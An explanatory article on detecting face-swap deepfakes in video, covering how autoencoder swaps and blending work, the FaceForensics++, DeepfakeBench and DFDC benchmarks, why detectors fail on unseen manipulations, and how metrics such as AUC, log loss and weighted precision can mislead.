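# Detecting face-swap deepfakes in video: the DFDC benchmark and why detectors fail on unseen manipulations

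## How face-swap videos are made and how a detector is trained

A face swap is a video in which the face of the person filmed, the target, is replaced with someone else's, the source. The body, the background and usually the expression stay as the camera recorded them. In *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset*, Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues (2020) use "deepfake" only when a neural network generates the new face, and "cheapfake" for a fake made with ordinary editing software. Free programs for making deepfakes run on a consumer graphics card, and people have used them for parody and for attacks on individuals. A forensic expert can examine one important video by hand, but nobody can examine the hundreds of thousands uploaded every day, so researchers train classifiers, called detectors, to score how likely a video is to be fake.

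These detectors do very well on the kind of fake they trained on and often badly on any other. Researchers at Microsoft and Peking University showed this early, in *Face X-ray for More General Face Forgery Detection* (2019), using Xception, an image-recognition network that is the field's usual baseline. Xception's AUC was above 0.99 on the manipulation method it had trained on and far lower on the others. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen fake scores higher than a randomly chosen real video, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In *Beyond Spatial Frequency*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) report that after training on three of the four manipulation methods in the best-known research dataset, Xception scores 0.512 on the fourth, which is close to chance. All four methods use the same original footage, so only the program that made the fakes is new.

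How that can happen depends on what a face-swap program does to a frame, and on how much of the result reaches the detector.

### How a program swaps a face

Most early deepfakes and most of the standard test sets are based on the deepfake autoencoder. An autoencoder is a network with an encoder, which compresses an image into a code, and a decoder, which rebuilds the image from that code. The deepfake version has one encoder and two decoders, one for each person.

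Making a face-swap video starts with finding and aligning the face. A face detector locates it in every frame, and a second step marks landmarks such as the eyes and nose. Dolhansky and colleagues compute the shift, rotation and scaling that best map the triangle formed by the two eyes and the nose onto a standard triangle. Every crop then shows a face of the same size in the same place. This lets the network use its capacity for detail and makes the finished face jitter less between frames.

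*FaceForensics++* (Rössler, Cozzolino and colleagues, 2019) used a common public version of the face-swap program, which takes in crops of only 64 by 64 pixels. In the encoder, four convolutional layers shrink each crop to a 4 by 4 grid and a fully connected layer mixes the grid's contents. The decoder then rebuilds the picture at full size. To train the network, the maker collects crops of both people. Crops of person A go through the encoder and decoder A, and crops of person B go through the same encoder and decoder B. In both cases, training adjusts the weights to bring the output closer to the input. Rössler and colleagues ran 200,000 rounds for each pair. The maker needs no footage of the two people in matching poses. Because both decoders share one encoder, training pushes the encoder towards what the two faces have in common, such as pose and lighting, and each decoder learns what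 is particular to its own person.

To make the swap, the program puts a frame of the target through the encoder and passes the resulting code to the source's decoder, which produces the source's face in the target's pose and lighting. No training example contained this combination. The swap works to the extent that the code is common to both people, and Dolhansky and colleagues found it weakest on glasses and extreme head poses. Each new pair of people needs a new model, which takes about a day to train on one graphics processor. Other programs, such as FSGAN, start from a general model and need only brief tuning for each person.

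What the decoder returns is a square picture of a face, and the program still has to put it back into the frame. For this it needs a mask, an image that marks which pixels belong to the new face. Programs usually draw the mask from the landmarks. Many stop at the eyebrows, which can leave the target's own brows showing above the new ones, so Dolhansky and colleagues extended theirs over the forehead. The last step is alpha blending, a weighted mix of the two pictures at every pixel:

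I = M·F + (1 − M)·B

Face-swap software blends the new face into the original frame using the formula I = M × F + (1 − M) × B. F is a pixel of the new face, usually after colour correction, B is the corresponding pixel of the original frame, M is the mask's value at that point, between 0 and 1, and I is the resulting pixel. M is 1 deep inside the face, where the new face completely replaces the old one, and 0 outside it, where the frame is unchanged. If an edge pixel has a mask value of 0.25 and a brightness of 180 in the new face and 140 in the original frame (on the usual scale from 0 to 255), the result is 0.25 × 180 + 0.75 × 140 = 150. The brightness changes from 140 to 180 over a few pixels, so the viewer sees no seam.

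Blending still leaves a trace, however well the colours match. Photographs carry random noise, and if it is equally strong in both pictures, its variance in the mixed pixel is M² + (1 − M)² times that in either picture. This factor is 0.625 at M = 0.25 and 0.5 at M = 0.5. A thin ring around the face is therefore smoother than the areas on either side of it. The Microsoft and Peking University team start from the more general observation that sensors, lenses and compression software leave marks that are fairly even across an untouched picture, and that pasting in part of another picture breaks this evenness.

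Many programs replace the plain mix with Poisson blending, which solves for pixel values that keep the local contrasts of the pasted face while matching the surrounding frame at the border. Rössler and colleagues used it for their deepfakes. Dolhansky and colleagues found that Poisson blending applied over the whole mask tended to fuse the two people into an average face that no longer resembled the source, so they confined it to a narrow band along the mask's edge. Finally, the program joins the frames back into a video and adds the original sound.

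### Reenactment, lip-sync and synthetic faces

A face swap changes who appears in a video. Face reenactment keeps the person's identity but changes their expression to match someone else's facial movements. Lip-sync changes only the mouth to fit a new soundtrack. In whole-face synthesis, a generator such as Google's Veo 3 makes the entire video without original footage.

Yermakov, Cech and colleagues (2025), in *Deepfake Detection that Generalizes Across Benchmarks*, point out that face swaps, reenactments and lip-syncs alter a small region and leave the rest of the footage genuine. All three can therefore have a border between altered and unaltered pixels. A fully synthetic video need not have one, so a detector that depends on blending traces may miss it. Research datasets often mix these categories under the name "deepfake", so a score on such a dataset may only partly reflect performance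 on face swaps.

### How a detector learns

Most detectors are image classifiers that score prepared frames and average the scores over the video. Yermakov and colleagues follow what has become the standard preparation procedure. They take 32 evenly spaced frames from each video, find the largest face in each with a face detector, and align it by its landmarks. They then enlarge the box around the face by a factor of 1.3, crop to it, and resize the crop to 224 by 224 pixels. The larger box keeps the edge of the face, where the blending happened, in the crop. They store the crops in a lossless format because further compression would add its own traces.

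Cropping frames to the face has a large effect on accuracy. Xception classified 82.01% of uncompressed images correctly when Rössler and colleagues gave it whole frames, and 99.26% when they gave it only the face. Cropping also makes the result depend on the face detector. In tests on the DFDC dataset, Yermakov and colleagues lost 185 of 2,500 real videos and 111 of 2,500 fakes because the software found no usable face, and their score covers only the remaining videos. Rössler and colleagues instead counted a tracking failure as a fake in their public benchmark. Choosing the largest face may also select the wrong person when two people share the screen.

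Before a crop reaches the network, the training program alters it at random. It may flip it, tilt it slightly, blur it, shift its colours or compress it as a JPEG. This augmentation is meant to stop the network from relying on properties unrelated to forgery. The crop then enters the backbone, a large network that turns an image into a list of features. Researchers rarely train a backbone from scratch. Rössler and colleagues took an Xception network that had already learned to recognise objects in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and replaced its last layer with one that has two outputs, real and fake. They trained only the new layer for three passes through the data, then the whole network for fifteen more, and kept the version that did best on validation videos.

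Training minimises cross-entropy. For each crop, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. If the crop is fake and the network gives "fake" a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.105; at 0.5 it is 0.693, and at 0.01 it is 4.6. Training adjusts the network's weights batch by batch to lower the average loss. Because their data had about four fake images for every real one, Rössler and colleagues weighted the images to even out the two classes. The loss depends only on the labels and the predicted probabilities, so any feature that separates the real training images from the fake ones will lower it, whether or not the feature has much to do with forgery.

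The network returns one probability per frame, but a user wants one per video, so detectors usually average the frame scores. Averaging reduces the effect of odd frames where the person blinks or turns away, but it also dilutes a short forgery. If 4 of 32 frames contain a swapped face and score 1.0, and the other 28 score 0.05, the video's score is about 0.17.

### FaceForensics++

The dataset that most research detectors train on is FaceForensics++, or FF++, which Rössler and colleagues released in 2019. They gathered 1,000 videos from YouTube, largely newsreaders, interviews and video blogs, and checked them by hand, because early trials had shown that the manipulation programs failed unless the face was nearly frontal and nothing covered it. They then ran four programs over all of them:

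| Method | What it changes | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFakes | identity | the autoencoder described above |
| FaceSwap | identity | fits a 3D face model and renders the source's face onto it, without learning |
| Face2Face | expression | transfers the source's expressions through a 3D reconstruction |
| NeuralTextures | expression, mouth only | a learned texture and a rendering network |

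Two of the four methods produce reenactments. Together, the four methods produced 4,000 fake videos with more than 1.8 million altered images. The videos are split by source, with 720 source videos for training, 140 for validation and 140 for testing.

Each video comes in three versions, because social networks compress whatever people upload. One is raw, and the other two are compressed with the H.264 video codec, one lightly (c23, which looks almost lossless) and one heavily (c40). A single Xception trained on all four methods reached an accuracy of 99.26% on raw images, 95.73% on c23 and 81.00% on c40. The 204 people Rössler and colleagues tested, mostly computer science students, scored 68.69%, 66.57% and 58.73% on a selection that was half real and half fake. Compression lowered Xception's accuracy more than people's because it removes the fine pixel statistics that Xception relies on.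 Training on more videos reduced this loss, with accuracy on c40 rising from 60.55% after training on 10 videos to 76.01% after 300.

The same paper includes an early sign that a detector can fail even on manipulation methods it was trained on. For a public benchmark, the team collected 1,000 more videos, manipulated some with the same four methods, resized and compressed them all by undisclosed amounts, and picked one challenging frame from each. The accuracy of the Xception trained on c40 footage fell to 70.10%. It caught 96.36% of the DeepFakes images but recognised only 52.40% of the genuine ones, labelling the rest fake. The benchmark differed from the training data in its processing and choice of frames.

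These accuracies are out of date. The fakes were made with tools from 2018 and 2019, and current detectors leave little room for improvement on the test set at light compression. The three variants that Yermakov and colleagues built have average AUCs between 0.980 and 0.989 over the four methods. FF++ is now mainly useful as the common training set, usually in its c23 version. Yermakov and colleagues noticed that its validation videos resemble its training videos so closely that every experiment soon reached a near-best validation score, with almost no sign of overfitting, so they assembled a validation set from other datasets.

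### DeepfakeBench and the trouble with comparing detectors

By the early 2020s dozens of papers were reporting scores on the same few datasets, but the scores were hard to compare. Research groups cropped faces differently, took different numbers of frames from each video and used different augmentations. Some scored single frames and others whole videos. *DeepfakeBench*, published by Yan, Zhang and colleagues in 2023, introduced a common framework to make results comparable. One script finds, aligns and crops every face with the DLIB software and resizes it to 256 by 256 pixels. The framework trains and tests every detector on 32 frames per video, with the same augmentations, optimiser and batch size, and scores each frame separately. The team evaluated 15 detectors on nine datasets, using FF++ c23 for training.

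Under equal conditions, plain classifiers scored almost as well as specialised ones. Xception, which has no components designed to detect forgery, averaged an AUC of 0.945 across the parts of FF++, against 0.953 for the best of the other 14 detectors. On eight datasets that none of the detectors had trained on, it averaged 0.772, against a best of 0.788. Yan and colleagues suspect that much of the improvement reported for new methods came from better pretraining or augmentation, and their tests are consistent with this. Pretraining on ImageNet raised Xception's AUC by about 0.10 on one unseen dataset. Augmentation helped less consistently. Removing all of it raised AUC on FF++ c23 by about 0.02, while blurring the training images helped on heavily compressed video and hurt on some unseen datasets.

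Later work has moved away from this standard. Yermakov and colleagues cite DeepfakeBench as the origin of their preprocessing, but they use a different face detector and smaller crops, and they score whole videos rather than single frames. Averaging over frames usually raises AUC because errors on single frames partly cancel out, so a frame-level figure from DeepfakeBench is not directly comparable with a video-level figure from a later paper. The first version of DeepfakeBench also included no motion-based detectors.

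### Does it help to look at motion?

A detector that compares frames should have an advantage over one that examines each frame alone. The autoencoder generates each frame independently, so small errors of alignment or colour vary between frames and can appear in playback as jitter or flicker. The problem is especially clear in another of the DFDC dataset's methods, which finds the source frame with the most similar expression for each target frame and warps it into place. Dolhansky and colleagues judged the results realistic enough as still images to fool a frame-by-frame detector, but immediately recognisable as fakes in motion. Their autoencoder swaps, however, stayed largely consistent over time, even though the program had made every frame separately.

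A video model takes a clip as input, while a frame-based detector takes a single picture. Kim and colleagues use 32 consecutive frames and crop the same region from each, because aligning each frame separately would disturb the motion they want to measure. Comparisons often include two earlier designs, FTCN (2021) and AltFreezing (2023). FTCN limits the spatial extent of its convolutions to a single pixel, so it relies mainly on changes over time. AltFreezing alternately freezes its spatial and temporal weights during training, so that the detector cannot rely on only one group.

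Kim and colleagues' own method applies a Fourier transform to each pixel's brightness over the 32 frames, which separates slow changes from rapid flicker. After training on the other three FF++ methods, a small network using only these spectra scored 0.777 on FaceSwap fakes, compared with 0.512 for Xception. Averaged over all four ways of leaving one method out, it scored 0.903 and Xception scored 0.779. An older design that feeds features of successive frames into a recurrent network scored only 0.476 on FaceSwap and 0.794 on average, so access to the frame sequence added almost nothing without a direct measurement of flicker.

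To test whether such models use time, Kim and colleagues shuffled the frames of each clip. AltFreezing's AUC on FF++ fell from 0.997 to 0.622, and that of their full model fell from 0.996 to 0.560. These drops show that both models depend on frame order. They are weaker evidence about the quality of the cues, because shuffling makes real videos flicker too, and a detector that only measured flicker would then label every clip fake.

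*Exposing and Mitigating Temporal Attack in Deepfake Video Detection* (2026) tested nine temporal detectors, including FTCN and AltFreezing, by suppressing features of the amplitude spectrum, which records how strong each frequency is in the input. On FF++, AUC fell by up to 41.2% for recurrent models, 36.8% for convolutional ones and 30.6% for transformers. The temporal parts of these detectors had relied on low-level frequency patterns, which can separate real from fake in one dataset but may be missing from the next. Kim and colleagues report a related weakness in their own model. Heavy compression flattens the fast fluctuations it needs, and its AUC drops from 0.997 on clean video to 0.880 on compressed video. Xception does far worse on compressed video, at 0.621.

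If motion held cues that survive a change of dataset, video models should outperform image models on datasets they have not trained on. The table gives video-level AUC on DFDC and on Celeb-DF v2, a collection of celebrity face swaps, for detectors trained only on FF++. SBI trains on real faces blended with altered copies of themselves. Forensics Adapter and DFD-FCG build on CLIP, an image encoder that OpenAI trained on pictures and their captions. GenD, by Yermakov and colleagues, adjusts a tiny share of a pretrained encoder's weights.

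| Detector | Input | Backbone | Celeb-DF v2 | DFDC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTCN (2021) | video | 3D ResNet-50 | 0.869 | 0.740 |
| SBI (2022) | frame | EfficientNet-B4 | 0.932 | 0.724 |
| AltFreezing (2023) | video | 3D ResNet-50 | 0.895 | – |
| DFD-FCG (2025) | video | CLIP | 0.950 | 0.818 |
| Forensics Adapter (2025) | frame | CLIP | 0.957 | 0.872 |
| GenD (2025) | frame | CLIP | 0.960 | 0.871 |
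| ConsistencyNet (2026) | video | V-JEPA 2.1 | 0.905 | 0.871 |

The rows come from different papers with different setups, so small differences between them mean little. The three CLIP rows are the fairest comparison because they share a backbone. Among them, the video model scores about five points lower on DFDC than either frame model. Switching from the older backbones to CLIP raised DFDC scores by more than any difference between frame and video models.

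Yermakov and colleagues also tested temporal modelling by adding a single self-attention layer to GenD that could compare the summary vectors of different frames. It brought no noticeable improvement over averaging the frame scores, which is evidence against this simple form of temporal modelling. The encoder probably loses details such as a slight tremor along the jaw when it reduces a frame to one vector, and a layer that compares those vectors cannot recover them. The paper lists the lack of temporal modelling as a limitation, and names poor lip synchronisation and motion artifacts as cues that GenD may be missing.

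*Can a World Model Predict a Deepfake Video?* (Gupta, Mandloi and colleagues, 2026) presents ConsistencyNet, a detector built on V-JEPA 2.1. V-JEPA 2.1 learned from natural video to predict the features of hidden parts of a clip. In ConsistencyNet, its encoder converts 16 frames into features at eight points in time. Its predictor then estimates the features of the last two or four points from a partly masked copy of the earlier ones. The system subtracts the features that the encoder computes for those last points from the complete clip, which gives the prediction residual. The hypothesis is that manipulated faces depart from the patterns of natural video, so fakes leave larger residuals than real clips. During training, one term in the loss penalises the network when a fake's residual does not exceed a real clip's by a set margin. A small classifier then uses the direction of the residual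 to classify the clip as real or fake.

The detector matches the best CLIP detectors in the table on DFDC and falls about five points short of them on Celeb-DF v2. Gupta and colleagues also remove or alter one part of the system at a time, which better tests the hypothesis that fakes are harder to predict than real videos. The full model averages 0.890 over four unseen datasets. The average falls to 0.847 without the margin term, and to 0.868 when the margin is reversed, so that training pushes the residuals of real clips above those of fakes. It falls to 0.766 when the predictor is kept frozen after training on natural video. If fakes were simply harder to predict, the frozen predictor should have done much better and the reversed margin much worse. Most of the system's strength seems to come from adapting the predictor to the labelled fakes of FF++, with a modest further gain from the idea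 that fakes are less predictable.

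## What the scores measure: log loss, AUC and precision

Most of the comparisons so far have used AUC, which measures only how well a detector ranks videos. Someone judging a single video also needs a cut-off score, and needs to know how often videos scoring above it are real. Other metrics cover these points, and a detector can do well on one metric and badly on another.

### Counting errors at a threshold

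To turn a detector's scores into labels, the user picks a threshold, often 0.5, and labels every video above it fake. True positives (TP) are fakes labelled fake, and false negatives (FN) are fakes labelled real. False positives (FP) are real videos labelled fake, and true negatives (TN) are real videos labelled real.

Suppose a detector scores five real videos at 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.70, and five fakes at 0.35, 0.45, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95. At a threshold of 0.5 it catches three fakes, misses two and raises one false alarm.

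| Metric | Formula | Ten videos |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN) | 7/10 = 0.70 |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 3/5 = 0.60 |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 1/5 = 0.20 |
| Balanced accuracy | ½ × [TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP)] | ½ × (0.60 + 0.80) = 0.70 |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 0.67 |

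Accuracy depends on the ratio of fake to real videos in the test set. On FF++, which has four fakes per real video, a program that labelled everything fake would be 80% accurate, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%. Precision also depends on the ratio, which matters a lot when fakes are rare. Recall and the false positive rate don't depend on it, because recall uses only fakes and the false positive rate uses only real videos.

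### Log loss

Log loss needs no threshold. It is the cross-entropy that detectors minimise in training, computed on the test videos:

Log loss = −(1/N) × Σ [y·ln p + (1 − y)·ln(1 − p)]

Here N is the number of videos, p is the detector's probability that a video is fake, and y is 1 if the video is fake and 0 if it is real. For the ten videos above, the average is 0.463. Almost half of the total comes from two videos, the real one at 0.70 and the fake one at 0.35.

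Log loss heavily penalizes confident mistakes. A wrong answer given with 99% confidence has a loss of 4.6, compared with 0.01 for a right one and 0.693 for an answer of 0.5. A detector that is always 99% confident has to be right about 85% of the time to match one that answers 0.5 for every video. If it is right 80% of the time, its log loss is 0.93. If it gave the same answers with 80% confidence, its accuracy would not change, but its log loss would fall to 0.50. Log loss therefore rewards calibration, meaning, for example, that about 80% of the videos given a probability of 0.8 are fake.

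For a log loss L, e^(−L) is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the detector gave to the right answers. The winning entry in the DFDC competition had a log loss of 0.42798 on the hidden test set, and e^(−0.42798) is 0.6518. Meta reported that entry's accuracy as 65.18%. The four-digit match suggests that Meta's figure is the log loss converted to a probability, not the share of videos labelled correctly.

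### AUC, average precision and equal error rate

AUC is an average over every possible pair of one fake and one real video, where a pair counts 1 if the fake has the higher score, ½ if the scores are equal and 0 otherwise. The ten videos above make 25 pairs. The fake at 0.35 scores higher than three real videos, the one at 0.45 higher than four, and the other three higher than all five, so AUC is 22/25 = 0.88. AUC stands for "area under the curve" because it also equals the area under the ROC curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate at every possible threshold.

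Average precision also uses the ranking, but it gives more weight to the top of the list. It is the average of the precision measured at each fake, going down the list from the highest score. In the example the precisions are 1, 1, 1, 4/5 and 5/7, which gives 0.90. A detector that scores at random gets roughly the share of fakes in the test set, so 0.75 is a fair result on a balanced set and a poor one on FF++.

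The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes the detector misses equals the share of real videos it flags as fake. At a threshold of 0.42, the example detector misses one fake in five and flags one real video in five, so its EER is 20%. Finding this threshold requires knowing which test videos are fake.

### When the threshold does not carry over

AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Dividing every score by ten would leave it unchanged, although no video would then reach 0.5. This seems harmless within a single dataset, where the user could move the threshold, but not when videos come from several sources and scores tend to be higher for some sources than for others.

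A detector can have an AUC of 1 on each of two datasets and a lower AUC when they are pooled. For example, it might score the real videos in dataset A 0.1 and 0.2 and the fakes 0.4 and 0.5, and score the real videos in dataset B 0.6 and 0.7 and the fakes 0.8 and 0.9. It ranks each dataset perfectly, but both fakes from A score below both real videos from B. Four of the sixteen real-fake pairs in the pooled data are therefore in the wrong order, and the pooled AUC is 0.75. A threshold of 0.55 labels everything in A real and everything in B fake, which gives 50% accuracy, and no single threshold does better than 75%.

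Nguyễn's doctoral thesis at the University of Luxembourg, *Modeling and Exploiting Vulnerabilities for Deepfake Detection* (2026), tests seven detectors on seven datasets. SBI, a detector trained on self-blended images, had an AUC of 0.868 on the DFDC preview, but its accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 was only 35.91%. It classified every real video correctly but detected only 27.83% of the fakes. These figures imply that about 89% of the test material is fake, so labelling everything fake would have been more accurate. SBI's best threshold on the preview, meaning the one that came closest to full recall with no false positives, was 0.19. For LAA-Net, a detector that concentrates on the pixels most likely to carry blending traces, the best threshold ranged from 0.03 on DFDC to 0.96 on a Google dataset of filmed actors.

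Training on more datasets does not by itself remove the problem. In *A Sanity Check for Multi-In-Domain Face Forgery Detection in the Real World*, Cheng, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained ten existing detectors on four datasets combined and tested them on the same four. The strongest detector, Effort, correctly labelled 98.52% of the fakes in Celeb-DF but only 52.10% of the real faces. On WildDeepfake, a dataset collected from the internet, it correctly labelled 65.51% of the fakes and 88.21% of the real faces. The same cut-off was too low for Celeb-DF and too high for WildDeepfake, even though the detector had been trained on both.

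EER hides this more thoroughly than AUC does, because it looks like an error rate that a user could expect to see. Speech researchers compare detectors of fake speech almost exclusively by EER, according to *When EER Hides Deployment Failure* (Zhou and Wang, 2026). *On Evaluating Quantum Kernel Robustness for Low-Resource Cross-Corpus Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports a classifier that, when moved to a new speech dataset, had an EER of 27% with the threshold chosen on the new data. With the threshold from training, its accuracy was 49%, about what guessing would give.

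The paper recommends resetting the threshold on a small labelled sample from the new source. *Beyond Frame-Level Accuracy* (2026) supports this reasoning for video. Its transformer detector kept a moderate AUC on unseen data while accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 collapsed, so it could still rank fakes above real videos to some extent, but 0.5 was no longer a suitable threshold. Resetting the threshold works only if the user knows where a video comes from and has labelled examples from the same source. A platform that receives uploads from everywhere may have neither.

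### Pooled AUC and the two metrics called Cross-AUC

The most direct way to expose the shift is to pool the scores from all test datasets and compute one AUC, as Cheng and colleagues do with their "Summarized AUC". Effort scored 0.895 on it, but its average accuracy was 78.39%, so even a detector with a good pooled AUC still needs a suitable threshold.

Two papers in 2026 proposed alternatives, both called Cross-AUC. In April, Luo, Chen and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking Cross-Domain Evaluation for Face Forgery Detection*, paired the real videos of one dataset with the fakes of another, computed an AUC for every such pairing and averaged the results. For datasets A and B above, one pairing gives 1 and the other 0, so the average is 0.5. On real detectors the average changed surprisingly little. Xception scored 0.775 on the usual average and 0.774 on the new one, and Forensics Adapter fell from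 0.905 to 0.881. A shift that lowers the AUC of one pairing tends to raise that of the reverse pairing, so averaging cancels much of the drop. The worst pairing, which was 0.665 for Forensics Adapter, is more revealing.

The June proposal, by Nguyen, Radoi and colleagues (2026), in *When AUC Misleads*, starts from the gap between real and fake scores within each dataset. Its authors measure the gap with the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance by which one would have to move the real scores to make their distribution match that of the fakes. They call the result polarity. A perfect detector, with every real video at 0 and every fake at 1, has a polarity of 1. Dataset A above has a polarity of 0.3 and dataset B of 0.2. The idea is that a wide gap leaves room for a threshold to be slightly wrong. The thesis by Nguyễn, the paper's first author, gives the formula:

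Cross-AUC = H(AUC) + 0.5 × [ −S(AUC) + |H(polarity) − S(polarity)| ]

H is the harmonic mean over the datasets, which gives low values extra weight, and S is the standard deviation. The score falls when AUC varies between datasets and usually rises with polarity. The table gives the thesis's results on seven datasets, including FF++, the training set. SLADD, RECCE and CADDM are research detectors from 2022 and 2023.

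| Detector | Average AUC | Pooled AUC | Cross-AUC (June) | Pooled accuracy at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forensics Adapter | 0.902 | 0.860 | 0.836 | 76.19% |
| LAA-Net | 0.883 | 0.865 | 0.865 | 45.35% |
| CADDM | 0.819 | 0.715 | 0.753 | 58.55% |
| SBI | 0.813 | 0.744 | 0.742 | 51.70% |
| RECCE | 0.811 | 0.769 | 0.733 | 68.12% |
| Xception | 0.747 | 0.690 | 0.685 | 58.53% |
| SLADD | 0.695 | 0.572 | 0.584 | 55.77% |

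The average of the separate AUCs overstates the pooled AUC for every detector, by between 0.02 and 0.12, while Cross-AUC comes within 0.04 of it. Cross-AUC makes only one change to the ranking, moving LAA-Net above Forensics Adapter. LAA-Net is Nguyễn's own detector, but pooled AUC also ranks it first, by half a point. Pooling also lifts RECCE from fifth place to third and drops CADDM from third to fifth, and Cross-AUC doesn't reflect either change. A user could not tell from either metric that LAA-Net catches only 35.59% of the pooled fakes at a threshold of 0.5. LAA-Net has the lowest pooled EER of the seven detectors, 21.4%, but also the lowest pooled accuracy.

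A deeper problem with the June formula is that every term comes from within a single dataset, so it cannot reflect cases where one dataset's fakes score below another's real videos. For datasets A and B it gives about 1.08, above the maximum AUC of 1, while the pooled AUC is 0.75. Lowering all of B's scores by 0.4 raises the pooled AUC to 1 but does not change the formula's result. The formula's close fit in the table is empirical, and Nguyễn chose the harmonic mean and the factor of 0.5 because they best matched the pooled AUC of these same detectors. When the thesis added an eighth dataset, of images edited by written instruction, Cross-AUC was still closer to the pooled AUC than the plain average was for six of the seven detectors. For LAA-Net it was further off, at 0.800 against a pooled AUC of 0.853 and a plain average of 0.842.

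Anyone with the scores needed for the Wasserstein distances can pool them and compute the pooled AUC directly. Nguyễn responds that pooled AUC alone does not explain why a detector gets worse on mixed data, whereas polarity does, and that average polarity and pooled AUC had a correlation of 0.96 across the seven detectors. This argument is a good reason to report polarity next to pooled AUC, but a weaker reason to merge the two into a single score.

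### Base rates and weighted precision

All of these test sets contain a far higher share of fakes than ordinary video traffic does. Dolhansky and colleagues say that deepfakes may make up less than one in a million videos in realistic traffic. For the same kinds of video, a detector would have the same recall and false positive rate in that traffic, but its precision would be lower.

The DFDC team's correction is weighted precision, which first appeared in Dolhansky, Howes and colleagues (2019), in *The Deepfake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Preview Dataset*:

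wP = TP / (TP + α·FP)

If there are x real videos for every fake in actual traffic and y in the test set, then α = x/y. Each false alarm in the test stands for α false alarms in actual traffic.

A detector with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate, tested on 5,000 real and 5,000 fake clips, catches 4,500 fakes and flags 250 real clips, so its precision is 4,500/4,750 = 0.947. With α = 100, or one fake per hundred real videos, its weighted precision is 4,500/(4,500 + 25,000) = 0.15. At one fake per million real videos, fewer than one alarm in 55,000 would be correct. For half of its alarms to be correct at that rate, the detector would have to flag fewer than one real video in a million. A test set with 5,000 real clips is too small to check this, because even one false alarm is a rate of 200 per million.

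The 2019 DFDC paper gives ten million real videos per fake as a realistic ratio, which would make α about 40 million for the preview dataset. The preview has so few real clips that each false positive would have changed the result sharply at that weight, so the paper uses α = 100. Even at this much lower weight, an Xception detector trained on FF++ had a precision of 0.930 but a weighted precision of about 0.12, and it caught 8.4% of the fakes.

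### Choosing a metric for the job

The measures that matter for screening a platform are precision at the real base rate of fakes and recall at the same threshold. The 2019 paper gives weighted precision at recalls of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, as a rough guide to how much human review it would take to find a few, half or nearly all of the fakes. AUC is a poor guide for this purpose because most of the area under the curve lies at false positive rates no platform could tolerate. For example, a detector that scores half of all fakes above every real video but cannot distinguish the other half from real videos has an AUC of 0.75. So does a detector that scores a quarter of real videos above every fake and the rest below every fake. The first can catch half the fakes with no false alarms, but the second cannot catch any without flagging a quarter of all real videos.

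Dolhansky and colleagues still used log loss for the competition, because weighted precision can be very small and noisy, and they only needed to rank the entrants.

Log loss suits a forensic analyst better. Experts have already picked out the suspicious videos, so fakes are common among them, and the detector's score is one more piece of evidence. A flag from the detector with 90% recall and 5% false positives multiplies the odds that a video is fake by 0.90/0.05 = 18. If the analyst thought beforehand that the video had a one in ten chance of being fake, a flag raises that to two in three. If the chances were even, it raises them to about 95%. A calibrated probability is more informative than a flag, because 0.55 and 0.99 call for different conclusions, and log loss is the metric here that penalises a detector for getting those probabilities wrong.

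The analyst still has to check the calibration on footage like the video in question. On the DFDC preview, SBI's best threshold is below 0.3, so a video that scores 0.3 is classified as fake even though the score seems to indicate a real one.

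## How the DFDC dataset was built

The DFDC preview was the trial version of a much larger dataset, which Facebook built for a public competition and released in 2020. Researchers still test on both. *Paired Geometric Supervision for Generalizable Deepfake Detection* (November 2026) includes them among its 17 unseen datasets.

### Why Facebook filmed its own actors

The face-swap datasets available in 2019 showed few people. DF-TIMIT had 43, UADFV 49 and Celeb-DF 59. The numbers were small mainly because an autoencoder needs about a day of training for every new pair of faces. Dolhansky and colleagues, who worked at Facebook, warned that a detector trained on so few faces can overfit to those people.

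UADFV, Celeb-DF and FF++ also had a consent problem, because they all used YouTube footage of people who had not agreed to have their faces swapped. Google Research's *Contributing Data to Deepfake Detection Research* had already described a dataset made from hundreds of videos of paid, consenting actors, but it included only 28 actors.

Facebook released the preview in October 2019. It has 5,244 clips of 66 actors, with fakes made using two face-swap methods. *Suppressing Gradient Conflict for Generalizable Deepfake Detection* (2025) splits the total into 1,131 real clips and 4,113 fakes. The comparison table by Dolhansky and colleagues mistakenly gives 5,244 as the number of fakes. Papers that report a preview score usually use only its test set, which *Learning Self-Consistency for Deepfake Detection* (2020) counts as 276 real clips and 504 fakes. Facebook collected comments from academic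 advisers over the next two months and released the full training set in December.

### Filming and consent

Facebook paid 3,426 actors for the full dataset. Each agreed to be filmed, to appear in a machine-learning dataset, and to have machine-learning models manipulate images of their face. Facebook AI's *Deepfake Detection Challenge launches with new dataset and Kaggle site* (2019) adds that the dataset contains no Facebook user data and that about 54% of the people in it are women.

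Each actor spoke for roughly 15 minutes across about 14 videos, filmed indoors and outdoors. They had no professional lighting or makeup, because the dataset was meant to reflect the harm deepfakes can do to private people as well as politicians. The cameras were good and most footage is in 1080p, since the resolution could be lowered later. The result was 48,190 videos averaging 68.8 seconds, or 38.4 days of footage.

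Meta AI later released most of this raw material as a separate dataset, the *Casual Conversations Dataset* (2021). It contains 45,186 of the recordings, in which 3,011 people in five American cities give unscripted answers to questions from an approved list. Participants can write to an address on the dataset's page to have their videos removed. Access to the fakes was stricter at first, when only researchers who accepted the licence and entered the challenge could download them.

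### Pairing people

Dolhansky and colleagues first picked 857 people for the training set. These people could form more than 360,000 pairs, and training an autoencoder for each pair would have taken almost 1,000 years on one graphics processor. The team instead paired people who looked alike, which also tended to give better swaps. This reduced the work to 6,683 pairwise models and 18 processor-years, or a little over a week on the 800 processors available. Even so, only 960 of the 3,426 actors appear in the finished dataset.

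Pairing by resemblance makes the fakes more convincing than random pairing would. But it leaves out a common problem for real forgers, who may need to put a particular person's face on a body that doesn't suit it. The number of fakes overstates their variety, because one trained model produced many clips. If the pairwise models had made all 104,500 fakes, each would have made about 16.

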